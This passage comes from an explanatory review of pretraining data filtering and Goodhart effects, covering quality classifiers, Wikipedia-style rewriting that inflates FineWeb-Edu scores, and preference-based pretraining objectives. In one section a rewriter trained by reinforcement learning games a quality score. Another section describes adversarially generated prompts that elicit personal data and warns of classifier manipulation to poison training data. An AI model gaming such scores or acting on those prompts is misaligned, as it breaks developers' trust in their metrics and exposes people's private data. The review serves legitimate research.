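With that adjustment, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat a single pass over RefinedWeb, a set ten times as large. Fang and colleagues' models had far more unique text for their size than the models behind the seemingly opposite Stanford result. Even at ten passes, they had two unique tokens per parameter, while a Stanford model with 330 million parameters had about 0.26 on RefinedWeb and 0.04 on DCLM-Baseline. Fang and colleagues expected heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline to lose to a few passes over RefinedWeb when data is much scarcer than compute.

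*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tests mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and unfiltered text in different proportions. Results consistently got worse as the share of unfiltered text grew, which suggests that the filter chooses better pages. Yet training on unfiltered pages without repeats beat training on strictly filtered pages with repeats. The paper concludes that an intermediate filter with some repetition would probably beat both.

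The training recipe also matters. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that training on repeated data works best with smaller batches (fewer tokens per update), and that repacking documents into new sequences on each pass also helps. Mohri and colleagues used batches of 524,288 tokens throughout, so one pass over their 14 million DCLM-Baseline tokens gave only about 27 updates. A better recipe would probably help the smallest datasets most, and the unfiltered sample might then need more compute to overtake them.

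There is separate evidence that conventional scores misrank pages. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) applies a second filter, based on a more detailed taxonomy, to web pages just below the top tier of a conventional quality ranking, and keeps about 10% of them. Models trained on these pages did better on reasoning and coding than models trained on the top tier, at every compute scale tested. Their loss was 13.7% lower on two programming tests. The second filter also found better programming data than the top tier among pages that standard pipelines often discard. Some of the gain may come from the extra round of selection, but a ranking that placed pages correctly for these tasks would not leave so much good material below the top tier.

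The Stanford result is therefore weak evidence for a Goodhart effect in the score. Scarcity could produce the same result even if the score were perfect, though *Unlocking Latent Value* suggests that real scores also contain harmful errors.

### Shuffled words and random strings

Discarding useful pages is harmful because they are scarce, but an unfiltered crawl also contains a lot of junk. To test how much junk a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds to their sample. For the first, they made up 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the second, they took Common Crawl pages from outside the sample and shuffled the words within each page.

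Adding any amount of shuffled pages made the 15-million-parameter model worse. With 330 million parameters, most of the mixtures containing shuffled pages beat the original sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. The exception had eight times as much shuffled text as original text, and the model's loss was still falling when training stopped. Random strings also did less damage to larger models, and a small amount slightly improved performance.

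The shuffled pages probably helped because they contained new information. If a page says that Paris is the capital of France, shuffling its words still leaves "Paris" and "France" on the same page. The experiment partly demonstrates scarcity again, since the models had so little text that even scrambled pages were useful.

A large model also seems able to recognise junk and treat it separately. Mohri and colleagues found that the advantage of adding shuffled pages disappeared on the first token of a document, where the model has no earlier text to indicate whether the page is shuffled. They did not expect larger models to overcome this.

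They offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. A linear model has to learn several tasks whose inputs don't overlap, and its rank r limits how many independent patterns it can represent. If the tasks together require patterns of strength σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise.

A model of rank r learns the r strongest patterns and misses the rest. Suppose 80% of the text is junk and 20% is useful, and the two require unrelated patterns that are otherwise equally strong. A rank-1 model does best overall by learning only the junk. A rank-2 model learns both, so removing the junk wouldn't help it.

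This theorem assumes unlimited data. It explains why junk needn't harm a large model, but not why the filtered datasets did worse, because under that assumption a filter that removed only junk would perform the same as no filter.

### When text is wrong

Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to help when text gives wrong answers. A model of any size will probably learn "The capital of France is Copenhagen" if it reads the sentence often enough. Unlike shuffled words, a false sentence can look exactly like a true one.

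They describe this with a model that answers a question by weighing the training examples most similar to it. Let P be the weighted share of those examples that give the right answer. If a filter keeps a fraction t of the right examples and f of the wrong ones, the probability of the right answer becomes

P·t / (P·t + (1 − P)·f).

Dividing by P and taking the logarithm gives the improvement in nats:

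−ln(P + (1 − P)·f/t).

The filter helps only if f is smaller than t. Suppose P is 90%. A filter that keeps 80% of the right examples and 40% of the wrong ones raises the probability of a right answer to about 95%. One that keeps 1% of the right examples and 2% of the wrong ones lowers it to about 82%. A strict filter could produce the second case if it removed nearly all of the misspelled forum posts about boilers and kept a few polished but mistaken pages.

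This formula measures only the effect of misranking. Its result would not change if a filter discarded 99% of the right examples and 99% of the wrong ones, but in real training the shortage of text would also matter.

To estimate how common wrong text is, the researchers searched Common Crawl for documents containing keywords from MMLU exam questions. They then asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer, and most did neither.

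| Subject | Supporting documents, on average | Refuting documents, on average | Share of these that support |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 94% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 94% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 92% |

If P is already 92%, even a perfect filter could improve the prediction by only about 0.08 nats. But Mohri and colleagues call this a very brief study, and they chose subjects whose rare keywords made the search easy. P might be much lower for claims that many people get wrong, such as popular medical myths. The check also doesn't cover accurate text that a developer wants to keep out of a model, such as hazardous technical knowledge.

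### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny next to Common Crawl, so the researchers repeated the comparison with larger samples, up to 10 billion tokens. To save compute, they compared the unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, or ten passes over 10 billion. The largest sample was about 15 times the size of the smallest but needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. With an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but seemed unable to on the largest.

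Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these crossing points in two ways, first by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then by assuming four passes over the data. Both suggest that the full 240-trillion-token pool would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute. The largest current training run they cite used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2,000 times less. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which is still ten times too little.

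The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks, because they predict similar compute for very different models. Training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. At 10³⁰ FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 passes over the pool, while four passes implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

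Many of the repeats in forty-two passes would also add little. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones at four or five passes for training runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes for runs of 300. The projection also goes far beyond the experiments, since the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. Each fitted line has only one point per model size.

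Duplicates add another uncertainty, because a small random sample contains few copies of the same page while the full crawl contains many. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline, but 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. Both the full pool and the filtered sets therefore hold less unique text than their token counts suggest, and it isn't clear which way this would move the crossing point.

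### Thresholds that depend on compute

Earlier research on images had found that the best threshold depends on compute. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues trained models to match images with captions, starting from a pool of 128 million pairs. They tested a popular filter, LAION, that kept the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched their images. When training covered 128 million examples, including repeats, the filter raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. The unfiltered pool did better beyond about 450 million examples, when each filtered pair had been used about 35 times.

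The researchers also used a different score to divide part of the pool into tiers. Data from the top tenth was the most useful when fresh, but after about four passes it was less useful than fresh data from the fourth tenth. Looser filters therefore became better as training got longer, as in the ten-group calculation.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, found a similar trend in language models that saw each document only once. Their method, BETR, scores web documents by how closely they resemble examples from chosen benchmarks. They compared filters that kept 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens and fitted a curve to the best choice at each compute budget C, in FLOP:

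best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25.

Under this formula, the share of data a developer should keep grows tenfold when compute grows 10,000-fold. In the paper's own estimates, the best share rises from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³ FLOP. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that larger models can extract useful information from noisier but more varied text. When they kept model size fixed and only trained for longer, the best share rose much more slowly. Model size therefore seems to matter more than training length, which fits the Stanford finding that small models gain little from unfiltered text.

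Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far below the Stanford estimate of 10³⁰. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Mizrahi and colleagues used Nemotron-CC, which had already had some filtering and also contains rewritten text. They also caution that the curve may have a different shape near 100%.

Another of their experiments shows a proxy failing where scarcity can't be the cause. They used BETR with two sets of benchmarks, Core (10 standard ones) and Noncore (39 others), and compared the results with the DCLM-Baseline classifier. Each method kept 10% of the tokens in the same collection, and each model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

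| Basis for the score | Core result | Noncore result |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to Core benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Resemblance to Noncore benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Selecting for Core gave the best Core result and the worst Noncore result. Mizrahi and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, because the Core benchmarks stopped being a good guide to general ability once the filter targeted them. Selecting for Noncore also gave the best Noncore result, but the model lost less elsewhere. In a related experiment with smaller training runs, Core performance stayed flat as the researchers increased the number of Noncore targets from one to five, then improved as they added more.

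## Educational scores and Wikipedia style: when documents change in response to the filter

The filters discussed so far score pages as their authors wrote them. But pages can also change before a classifier scores them, and language models have made it cheap to rewrite billions of them. Such changes make causal Goodhart possible, which can't arise when a developer only sorts a fixed collection, and they make adversarial Goodhart much easier. The most direct evidence concerns the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages from the AI company Hugging Face.

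### How the classifier learned to rate pages

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. To select it, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) had Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Llama scored each page by adding up points. A page earned its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, and its third for coherent text that introduced ideas from the school curriculum. The instructions focused on school-level knowledge so that Llama wouldn't favour highly technical pages.

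The researchers then trained a small model to imitate the ratings. It converts a page into a list of numbers, takes their weighted sum, and rounds the result to a whole number, so a page with a raw score above 2.5 passes a threshold of 3.

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82% at that threshold, which seems to be an average of two quite different results. Hugging Face's documentation for the model, *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, gives counts comparing the classifier's ratings with Llama's on about 47,000 pages held back from training. From those counts, the F1 score is 97% for pages below the threshold but only 68% for pages that reach it.

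| Classifier's score | Share of pages | Average rating by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 60.8% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 23.8% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 6.5% | 2.9 |
| 4 or 5 | 1.0% | 3.7 |

Average ratings keep rising to the top of the scale, so ordinary pages show no sign of extremal Goodhart, at least if Llama's ratings are right.

According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb* report, educational-score thresholds above 3 improved results on knowledge and reasoning tests but significantly lowered them on PIQA and HellaSwag, in short training runs on 8 billion tokens from a single crawl. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, often about an everyday activity. The developers chose 3 as the best compromise, which removed 92% of the data and left 1.3 trillion tokens. They also released a version with a threshold of 2, which has 5.4 trillion tokens.

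In a longer run on 350 billion tokens, filtering at a threshold of 3 raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC's science questions from 46% to 57%. Accuracy fell slightly on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. A classifier that correctly identifies educational pages could produce this pattern, because common sense probably comes largely from pages with no educational purpose. The failure would then be in the link between the pages and the model's behaviour, as with the forum posts about boilers.

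The filter also changed the mix of subjects and styles, favouring education and history over business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better than models trained on FineWeb did, but predicted Reddit posts worse. Hugging Face warns that the classifier may overfit to academic-looking text at higher scores, and recommends a threshold of 3.

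### The same pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone could change the score. They had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, a language model, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA.

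| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that crossed the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The 6% for FineWeb-Edu comes from the body of the paper, while the abstract gives about 7%. About 1% of pages crossed a threshold of 4 under the same classifier. In a separate test on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject domains, FineWeb-Edu's average score rose in every domain. All three classifiers use the same model to turn text into numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

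These percentages are large relative to the share of pages that pass the filter. In Hugging Face's held-out sample, 7.5% of pages scored 3 or more, so another 6% would enlarge the kept set by about four fifths if no page dropped out. Only 1% scored 4 or more, so another 1% would double that set. On these rough figures, a stricter threshold gives no protection against rewritten pages, because it removes at least as large a share of ordinary pages as of rewritten ones.

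Some of the increase may be deserved. Llama was instructed to give credit for organisation and clear writing, and tidying a muddled lesson on fractions does make it more useful. Other increases are harder to defend. A tea drinker's note about a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it rose from 0.52 to 2.76 when it was rewritten as an encyclopaedia entry. That is enough to pass the threshold of 3 after rounding, though the new version would be no more useful to a teacher. A post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score for a lesson on binary code, already 4.17, barely changed.

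To test whether the problem began with the ratings, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 documents using the same instructions as Llama, with three students per document. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly later version of the model that supplied the training labels.

That gap doesn't apply to ordinary pages, because of how the researchers chose the documents. They started from the pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, where style is most likely to mislead a rater, and drew a sample with Llama's ratings spread evenly from 0 to 5. An even spread averages 2.5, but Llama's ratings in Hugging Face's held-out sample averaged only 1.3. The 100 documents therefore probably included far more highly rated pages than a random sample would, and Llama had rated some of those pages highly only by mistake.

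This is regressional Goodhart in the choice of test documents, and it would create a gap even if Llama did not overrate documents in general. Suppose that 70% of the variance in Llama's ratings reflects differences that people would also see, and that the pool had the same average as Hugging Face's sample. People would then rate the chosen documents about 0.36 points lower than Llama did. That share would have to be as low as 35% to explain the whole 0.77-point gap. Llama probably overrated these pages, but by less than 0.77 points.

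### When style becomes a lever

When the pages in a crawl haven't changed in response to the filter, an encyclopaedic style is a useful clue that a page is educational. People who write that way are usually explaining something, so a classifier that favours the style will find some educational pages. It will also make mistakes, such as ranking a formal article with little substance above an excellent but chatty lesson.

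After rewriting, the tea note and the lesson both look like Wikipedia, so the style no longer indicates which of them explains anything. A developer who rewrote a crawl and then kept the pages that scored 3 or more would have the same problem as the developer who added a byline to every page. In the experiment, rewriting clearly raised the scores, which is half of this failure. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train a language model on the rewritten pages, so they did not test whether the pages had also become better training data.

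Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on many languages and used it to filter Chinese web text. Average accuracy rose from 40.2% without filtering to 42.4%. But they couldn't tell whether the classifier had learned something about meaning or formatting patterns, such as Wikipedia markup, that its trusted examples shared across languages. Either would work for selecting from existing pages, but a classifier that relies on formatting will fail once someone reformats the pages.

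### Whether rewritten pages train better models

Developers already rewrite pages on a large scale. NVIDIA's dataset Nemotron-CC (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) includes 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text. Three classifiers rank every page, and each page keeps the highest of its three ranks. Su and colleagues sorted the pages into 20 bands by rank. For each band, they continued training a partly trained model on a mixture that included the band's pages. They then used the models' benchmark results, not classifier rank alone, to group the bands into five quality levels.

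A language model then rewrites documents in the lowest level in Wikipedia style to remove noise and errors. It rewrites those in the highest level in several formats, including questions with answers and lists of facts, so that a model can train on the same material again without repeating identical text. A page's new style can't raise its score because scoring happens before rewriting.

Rewriting pages can improve the models trained on them, which wouldn't happen if it only raised classifier scores. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, and rewriting the low-scoring pages raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 54.0%. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, also found a gain when they started from pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, got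 mixed results with a different procedure. They rewrote the pages first and then used the DCLM classifier to keep the highest-scoring rewrites, so a change of style could influence selection.

| Experiment with Wikipedia-style rewriting | Model size | Result without rewriting | Result with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 8 billion | 52.5 | 54.0 |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 11.8 | 13.1 |
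| Yu and Xiong | 400 million | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| Yu and Xiong | 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| Yu and Xiong | 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 34.0 |

The three groups used different tests, so scores can only be compared within a row. In Yu and Xiong's experiments, the models trained without rewritten text had to repeat their data about twice as often, which makes the worse result with rewritten text at 2.8 billion parameters more striking. Yu and Xiong suggest that the rewritten text was too uniform and had drifted too far from the original. Scoring after rewriting may also have contributed, but the groups used different rewriting models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the order of the steps.

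Stronger evidence against a pure Goodhart reading comes from pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 0 or 1. Niklaus and colleagues had a model rewrite these pages as tutorials, then replaced half of a training set of high-scoring pages with them. The result rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Some of that gain could come from greater variety rather than the rewriting, and testing a mixture with the original low-scoring pages would help to separate the two. Still, the original pages contained something useful that their scores did not reflect.

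Among the formats, mathematical word problems scored 15.3 and tables 14.8, both well above Wikipedia style. All the new formats scored below ordinary web text from DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, the same two tests where strict educational thresholds lowered scores.

Rewriting can also lose facts. In Su and colleagues' experiment, MMLU accuracy fell from 48.2% to 47.1% although the average score rose. They suspected that rewriting had introduced misinformation but did not check the rewritten pages against the originals. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese text, also found that rewriting could slightly lower results on general-knowledge tasks. Rewriting can therefore make a page more readable but less accurate, and a score based on style would measure only the improvement in readability.

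Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, compared the quality scores of 10,000 pages before and after rewriting and found almost no relation between them. When they combined the top 10% of original pages with the top 10% of rewrites, about 82% of the added documents came from pages that the filter would normally have discarded. They scored the two versions with different classifiers, which may have weakened the relation. Models trained on the combined data matched or beat models that had twice as much high-quality web text, so the selected rewrites were useful for training as well as high-scoring.

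### Training a rewriter to raise the score

The rewriting models in these pipelines follow a prompt and are not trained to earn higher scores. Yu and Xiong instead trained a rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for increasing a page's score from DataMan, a language model that rates text on 13 criteria such as coherence and focus. Their rewriter is therefore a policy, but the text it optimizes for high scores is training data for a language model, not the answers given by the language model trained on its output.

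The researchers also rewarded the rewriter for preserving the page's meaning and structure and for controlling its length. Without these extra rewards, the DataMan score quickly reached a high level while all three other measures fell sharply. The researchers then trained 400-million-parameter models on each kind of rewritten text, mixed with original pages.

| Training data | Core score |
|---|---|
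| Original pages only | 18.9 |
| Rewrites from a prompted model | 19.8 |
| Rewrites from a model trained on quality alone | 19.5 |
| Rewrites from a model trained on quality and faithfulness | 21.7 |

Training the rewriter on the quality score alone raised that score a great deal but gave the trained model no improvement over prompting the rewriter. The difference between 19.8 and 19.5 may be noise, but this is still a much clearer Goodhart effect than anything in the prompted pipelines. The faithfulness rewards limited the effect, roughly as a KL penalty does in ordinary reward training.

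### Web authors as the other party

The people who write web pages can be the second party in adversarial Goodhart because they can influence which pages pass the filter, whereas the trained language model has no such influence in a single round of filtering.

Search engines have dealt with this for decades. They rank pages by signs of usefulness, such as links from other sites, and some site owners respond by buying links or stuffing their pages with popular search terms. Training filters currently offer a weaker incentive, because a site owner can see visitors arrive after a page climbs the search results but usually can't tell whether a page has entered a training set. But FineWeb-Edu's classifier is free to download, so anyone can score a page before publishing it, and a company that wants chatbots to recommend its products has a reason to write pages that score well. Klimaszewski and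 Andruszkiewicz also warn that malicious actors could exploit weaknesses in these classifiers to get harmful material into training data.

Pages may also drift towards high scores even if nobody is trying to pass a filter. Hugging Face counted phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "rich tapestry", in successive crawls. Their frequency was roughly stable until early 2023 and then rose steeply. If people use chatbots to turn rough notes into tidy explanatory prose, they are doing something like the Wikipedia experiment on their own pages. Hugging Face saw no sign that the newer crawls made small models worse, though it wasn't sure this would hold in much larger training runs.

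A strict threshold makes deliberate manipulation more damaging. Suppose authors tune 0.1% of the pages in a crawl to score at least 4, and ordinary pages score as they did in Hugging Face's sample. The tuned pages would make up about 1.3% of the kept set at a threshold of 3, but about 9% at a threshold of 4. Raising the threshold helps against manipulation only if it exceeds the scores authors can reach.

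Combining classifiers can help or hurt, depending on how their scores are combined. Nemotron-CC uses the highest of three ranks, so an author needs to inflate only one classifier's score. Requiring several classifiers to agree would be safer but would discard many more pages. When Su and colleagues compared the high-quality pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers, only 10% of the pages on either list were on both. A less wasteful precaution might be to include rewritten pages in the classifier's training data, with ratings from people who have compared them with the originals. The classifier could then learn not to rate a note about tea more highly just because it is written in the style of an encyclopaedia.

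## Preference scores used as filters, labels and rewards in pretraining

A developer who has scored a collection can use the scores to delete text. The developer can also keep all the text and use the scores as labels that the model reads, or as weights that make some sentences count more than others. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared these uses by training small language models from scratch with the same scores. They thought filtering alone would remove too much text, because good text is scarce and less varied text can make a model less capable and less robust. They wanted the model to learn from undesirable text without imitating it.

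### Five ways to use one score

Ordinary pretraining maximises log π(x), the log-probability that the model π gives to a document x. Korbak and colleagues divided each document into segments (sentences of prose or lines of code) and gave each segment xᵢ a reward Rᵢ, which is at most 0 and lower for less desirable text.

Filtering averages the rewards over a document and compares the result with a threshold t. The objective is

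log π(x) if the average reward is above t, and 0 otherwise.

The filter kept about the highest-scoring quarter of documents. Every model trained on the same total number of tokens, so the filtered model made about four passes over its data. The 1/k cap meant that no kind of document could become more than four times as common as it was before filtering.

Conditional training keeps every document but puts a tag cᵢ before each segment, meaning "good" if the reward reaches t and "bad" if it doesn't. The objective is ordinary next-word prediction on the tagged text:

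log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …).

To generate text, the developer gives the model the good tag and lets it continue. In the toxicity task, only about the safest 5% of sentences had that tag, so most sentences tagged bad were harmless. If the model learned the tagged text perfectly, the sentence it wrote after a good tag would resemble the sentences tagged good, as if a filter had removed the rest, but the model would also have learned from the other 95%.

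Unlikelihood training treats good segments in the ordinary way and lowers the probability of every token in the bad ones:

Σ(good) log π(xᵢ) + α·Σ(bad) Σⱼ log(1 − π(xᵢⱼ)).

Here xᵢⱼ is token j of segment i, and α sets the strength of the second term. Because that term covers every token, a sentence with one insult also teaches the model to avoid the harmless words around it.

Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by a weight that depends on its reward:

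Σ exp(Rᵢ/β)·log π(xᵢ).

Advantage-weighted regression also trains the model to predict the reward at each token. It then weights the token by how far the actual reward exceeds the prediction Vᵢⱼ:

α·Σ exp((Rᵢ − Vᵢⱼ)/β)·log π(xᵢⱼ) − (1 − α)·Σ (Vᵢⱼ − Rᵢ)².

Both methods come from reinforcement learning, and their exponential weights resemble those of reward training with a KL penalty. But the weights apply to existing text, so training involves no search for high-scoring text. The weighting can also be quite weak. For toxicity, rewards ran from −1 to 0 and the researchers used β = 1 for reward-weighted regression, so the most toxic sentence still got 37% (e⁻¹) of the weight of a harmless one. Even a model that learned the weighted data perfectly would write such sentences at least 37% as often as one trained without the weights.

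### Tasks and results

The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The training text was 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large open text collection, for the first two tasks below, and 1.5 million Python files for the third.

| Task | Undesirability score | Filter threshold | Segments with the good tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | probability of toxicity, from the classifier Detoxify | 0.00078 | at most 0.00056 |
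| Avoiding personal information | items detected per character, from the program Scrubadub | about 1 per 3,500 characters | no items detected |
| Following Python's style guide | violations per character, from the program pycodestyle | about 1 per 420 characters | no violations |

The reward is the negative of this score. To test a model, Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts and averaged their undesirability scores, calling the average the misalignment score. They also fine-tuned the language models, but not the code models, on GLUE, a set of text classification tasks.

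| Objective | Misalignment score | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models | Robustness to adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0141 on toxicity | 72.1 | 72.1 | usually the worst |
| Filtering | best on code, second-best elsewhere | 71.0 | 71.4 | among the best |
| Conditional training | 0.0011 on toxicity; best except on code | 71.4 | 72.5 | among the best |
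| Unlikelihood | large drop on toxicity, small drops elsewhere | 68.8 | 72.9 | best on toxicity, worst on personal information |
| Reward-weighted regression | slight improvement | 58.2 | 70.1 | better than ordinary training |
| Advantage-weighted regression | slight improvement | 66.0 | 72.7 | better than ordinary training |

A model with random initial weights scored 53.4 on GLUE, so in the toxicity task, reward-weighted regression lost most of the benefit of pretraining. The reward weighting may not be the main reason, because both regression methods used batches 16 times as large as those for the other objectives in that task, and so made a sixteenth as many updates.

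The researchers also measured each model's KL divergence from GPT-3, or from a code model for the Python task, as a rough guide to general ability. They estimated it from text generated by GPT-3 or the code model. Conditional training offered the best trade-off between KL divergence and the misalignment score on toxicity. On the other two tasks, no objective beat it on both measures, and filtering had the largest penalty. KL divergence from GPT-3 favours models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was.

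Other tests of ability gave mixed results. Conditional training was slightly better than ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage. On programming problems, ordinary training did better than the alternatives, though filtering matched it when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

For the adversarial test, another language model, InstructGPT, wrote prompts meant to provoke bad outputs. In each of ten rounds, it saw four examples, mostly effective ones, and wrote 20 more. Every model's scores rose without levelling off. The averages also didn't show some bad cases. The most effective prompt listed against the conditionally trained personal-information model was a row of email addresses, and responses to it averaged 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the most effective prompt listed against the ordinary model.

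Using the preference scores from the start of training worked better than adding them later. On personal information, conditional training throughout gave a misalignment score of 0.0013 (lower is better). Fine-tuning an ordinary model with the preference scores gave 0.0018 when fine-tuning made up half of the training and 0.0023 when it made up a tenth.

### The same program as trainer and judge

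Korbak and colleagues' experiments can't show whether the scores diverged from the properties they were meant to measure, because the same programs scored both the training text and the models' outputs. Any mistake in the scores would affect both. GLUE and the other capability tests were independent of the scores, but they didn't measure toxicity, privacy or code style.

The mismatch between the score and the developer's goal matters least for code, where the developer mostly wants what pycodestyle checks. It matters more for personal information, because Scrubadub counts the name of any person, place or organisation as well as phone numbers and addresses. A page about the French Revolution would score badly, while a page that writes out someone's email address in words might pass. A model could learn to avoid naming historical figures and still leak addresses, and its misalignment score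 would improve. Filtering with this score probably removed a lot of history and news, which may be one reason it reduced general ability so much.

In an earlier study that used human judges, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered the C4 web dataset with toxicity scores from Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and generated 25 continuations for each prompt. The last three columns give the chance that at least one continuation received a Perspective score above 0.5.

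| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

Stricter filters mostly lowered toxicity, but further reductions required removing many more documents. On toxic prompts, removing the first 15% of documents cut the chance of toxic output by 24 percentage points, and removing another 63% cut it by only 22 more. Perspective's scores are meant to be probabilities of toxicity, and only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or higher. Judging by these scores, more than 99% of the documents that the strictest filter removed were more likely harmless than toxic.

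At least three people then rated each of 300 outputs per setting. Average human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the models really had become less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, which combined training filters with controls on the model's output, raters often disagreed with Perspective's high scores.

Some disagreement of this kind would arise even if the classifier were no worse on the new outputs. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, 91% of the flagged texts are toxic. If only 0.5% of outputs are toxic, only 31% of the flagged texts are. Welbl and colleagues concluded that once toxicity was low, the automatic score was of limited use for reducing it further. Korbak and colleagues' lowest scores might have a similar problem, since nobody checked them against human ratings.

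### Whose text a toxicity filter removes

Toxicity filters are more likely to remove harmless pages written in African-American English or about minority groups, because classifiers trained on biased labels give such pages higher toxicity scores. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two biases in these labels. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are unusually common in toxic examples.

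Xu and colleagues tested the consequences on GPT-2 by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. One method of steering outputs away from toxicity raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. These factors correspond to loss increases of about 0.7 and 1.5 nats per token.

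The gap widened with stronger detoxification. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. With the strongest setting of another steering method, the ratio was almost 400. Human judges also rated the detoxified models' continuations lower in quality when the prompt was in African-American English.

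These experiments changed or steered a finished model, so the numbers don't directly measure what a pretraining filter does. One method, further training on comments labelled non-toxic, is closer to filtering and had the same bias. Welbl and colleagues, who filtered pretraining data, also report that reducing toxicity scores made their models disproportionately worse on text by and about marginalised groups.

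The classifier's errors depend on the kind of text, as in the most likely explanation of Gao's results. A stricter threshold therefore removes more of the text that it wrongly rates as toxic. The harm would barely change averages over the whole web, because the affected text is a small part of it.

### When cleaner data doesn't give a better-behaved model

When a filter only selects pages, causal Goodhart can't arise between a page's score and its content. It can arise between the training set and the model, because filtering does change the training set. Korbak and Welbl's experiments might suggest that a training set's average toxicity is a good proxy for how the finished model will behave, but lowering that average by filtering may not improve the model's behavior.

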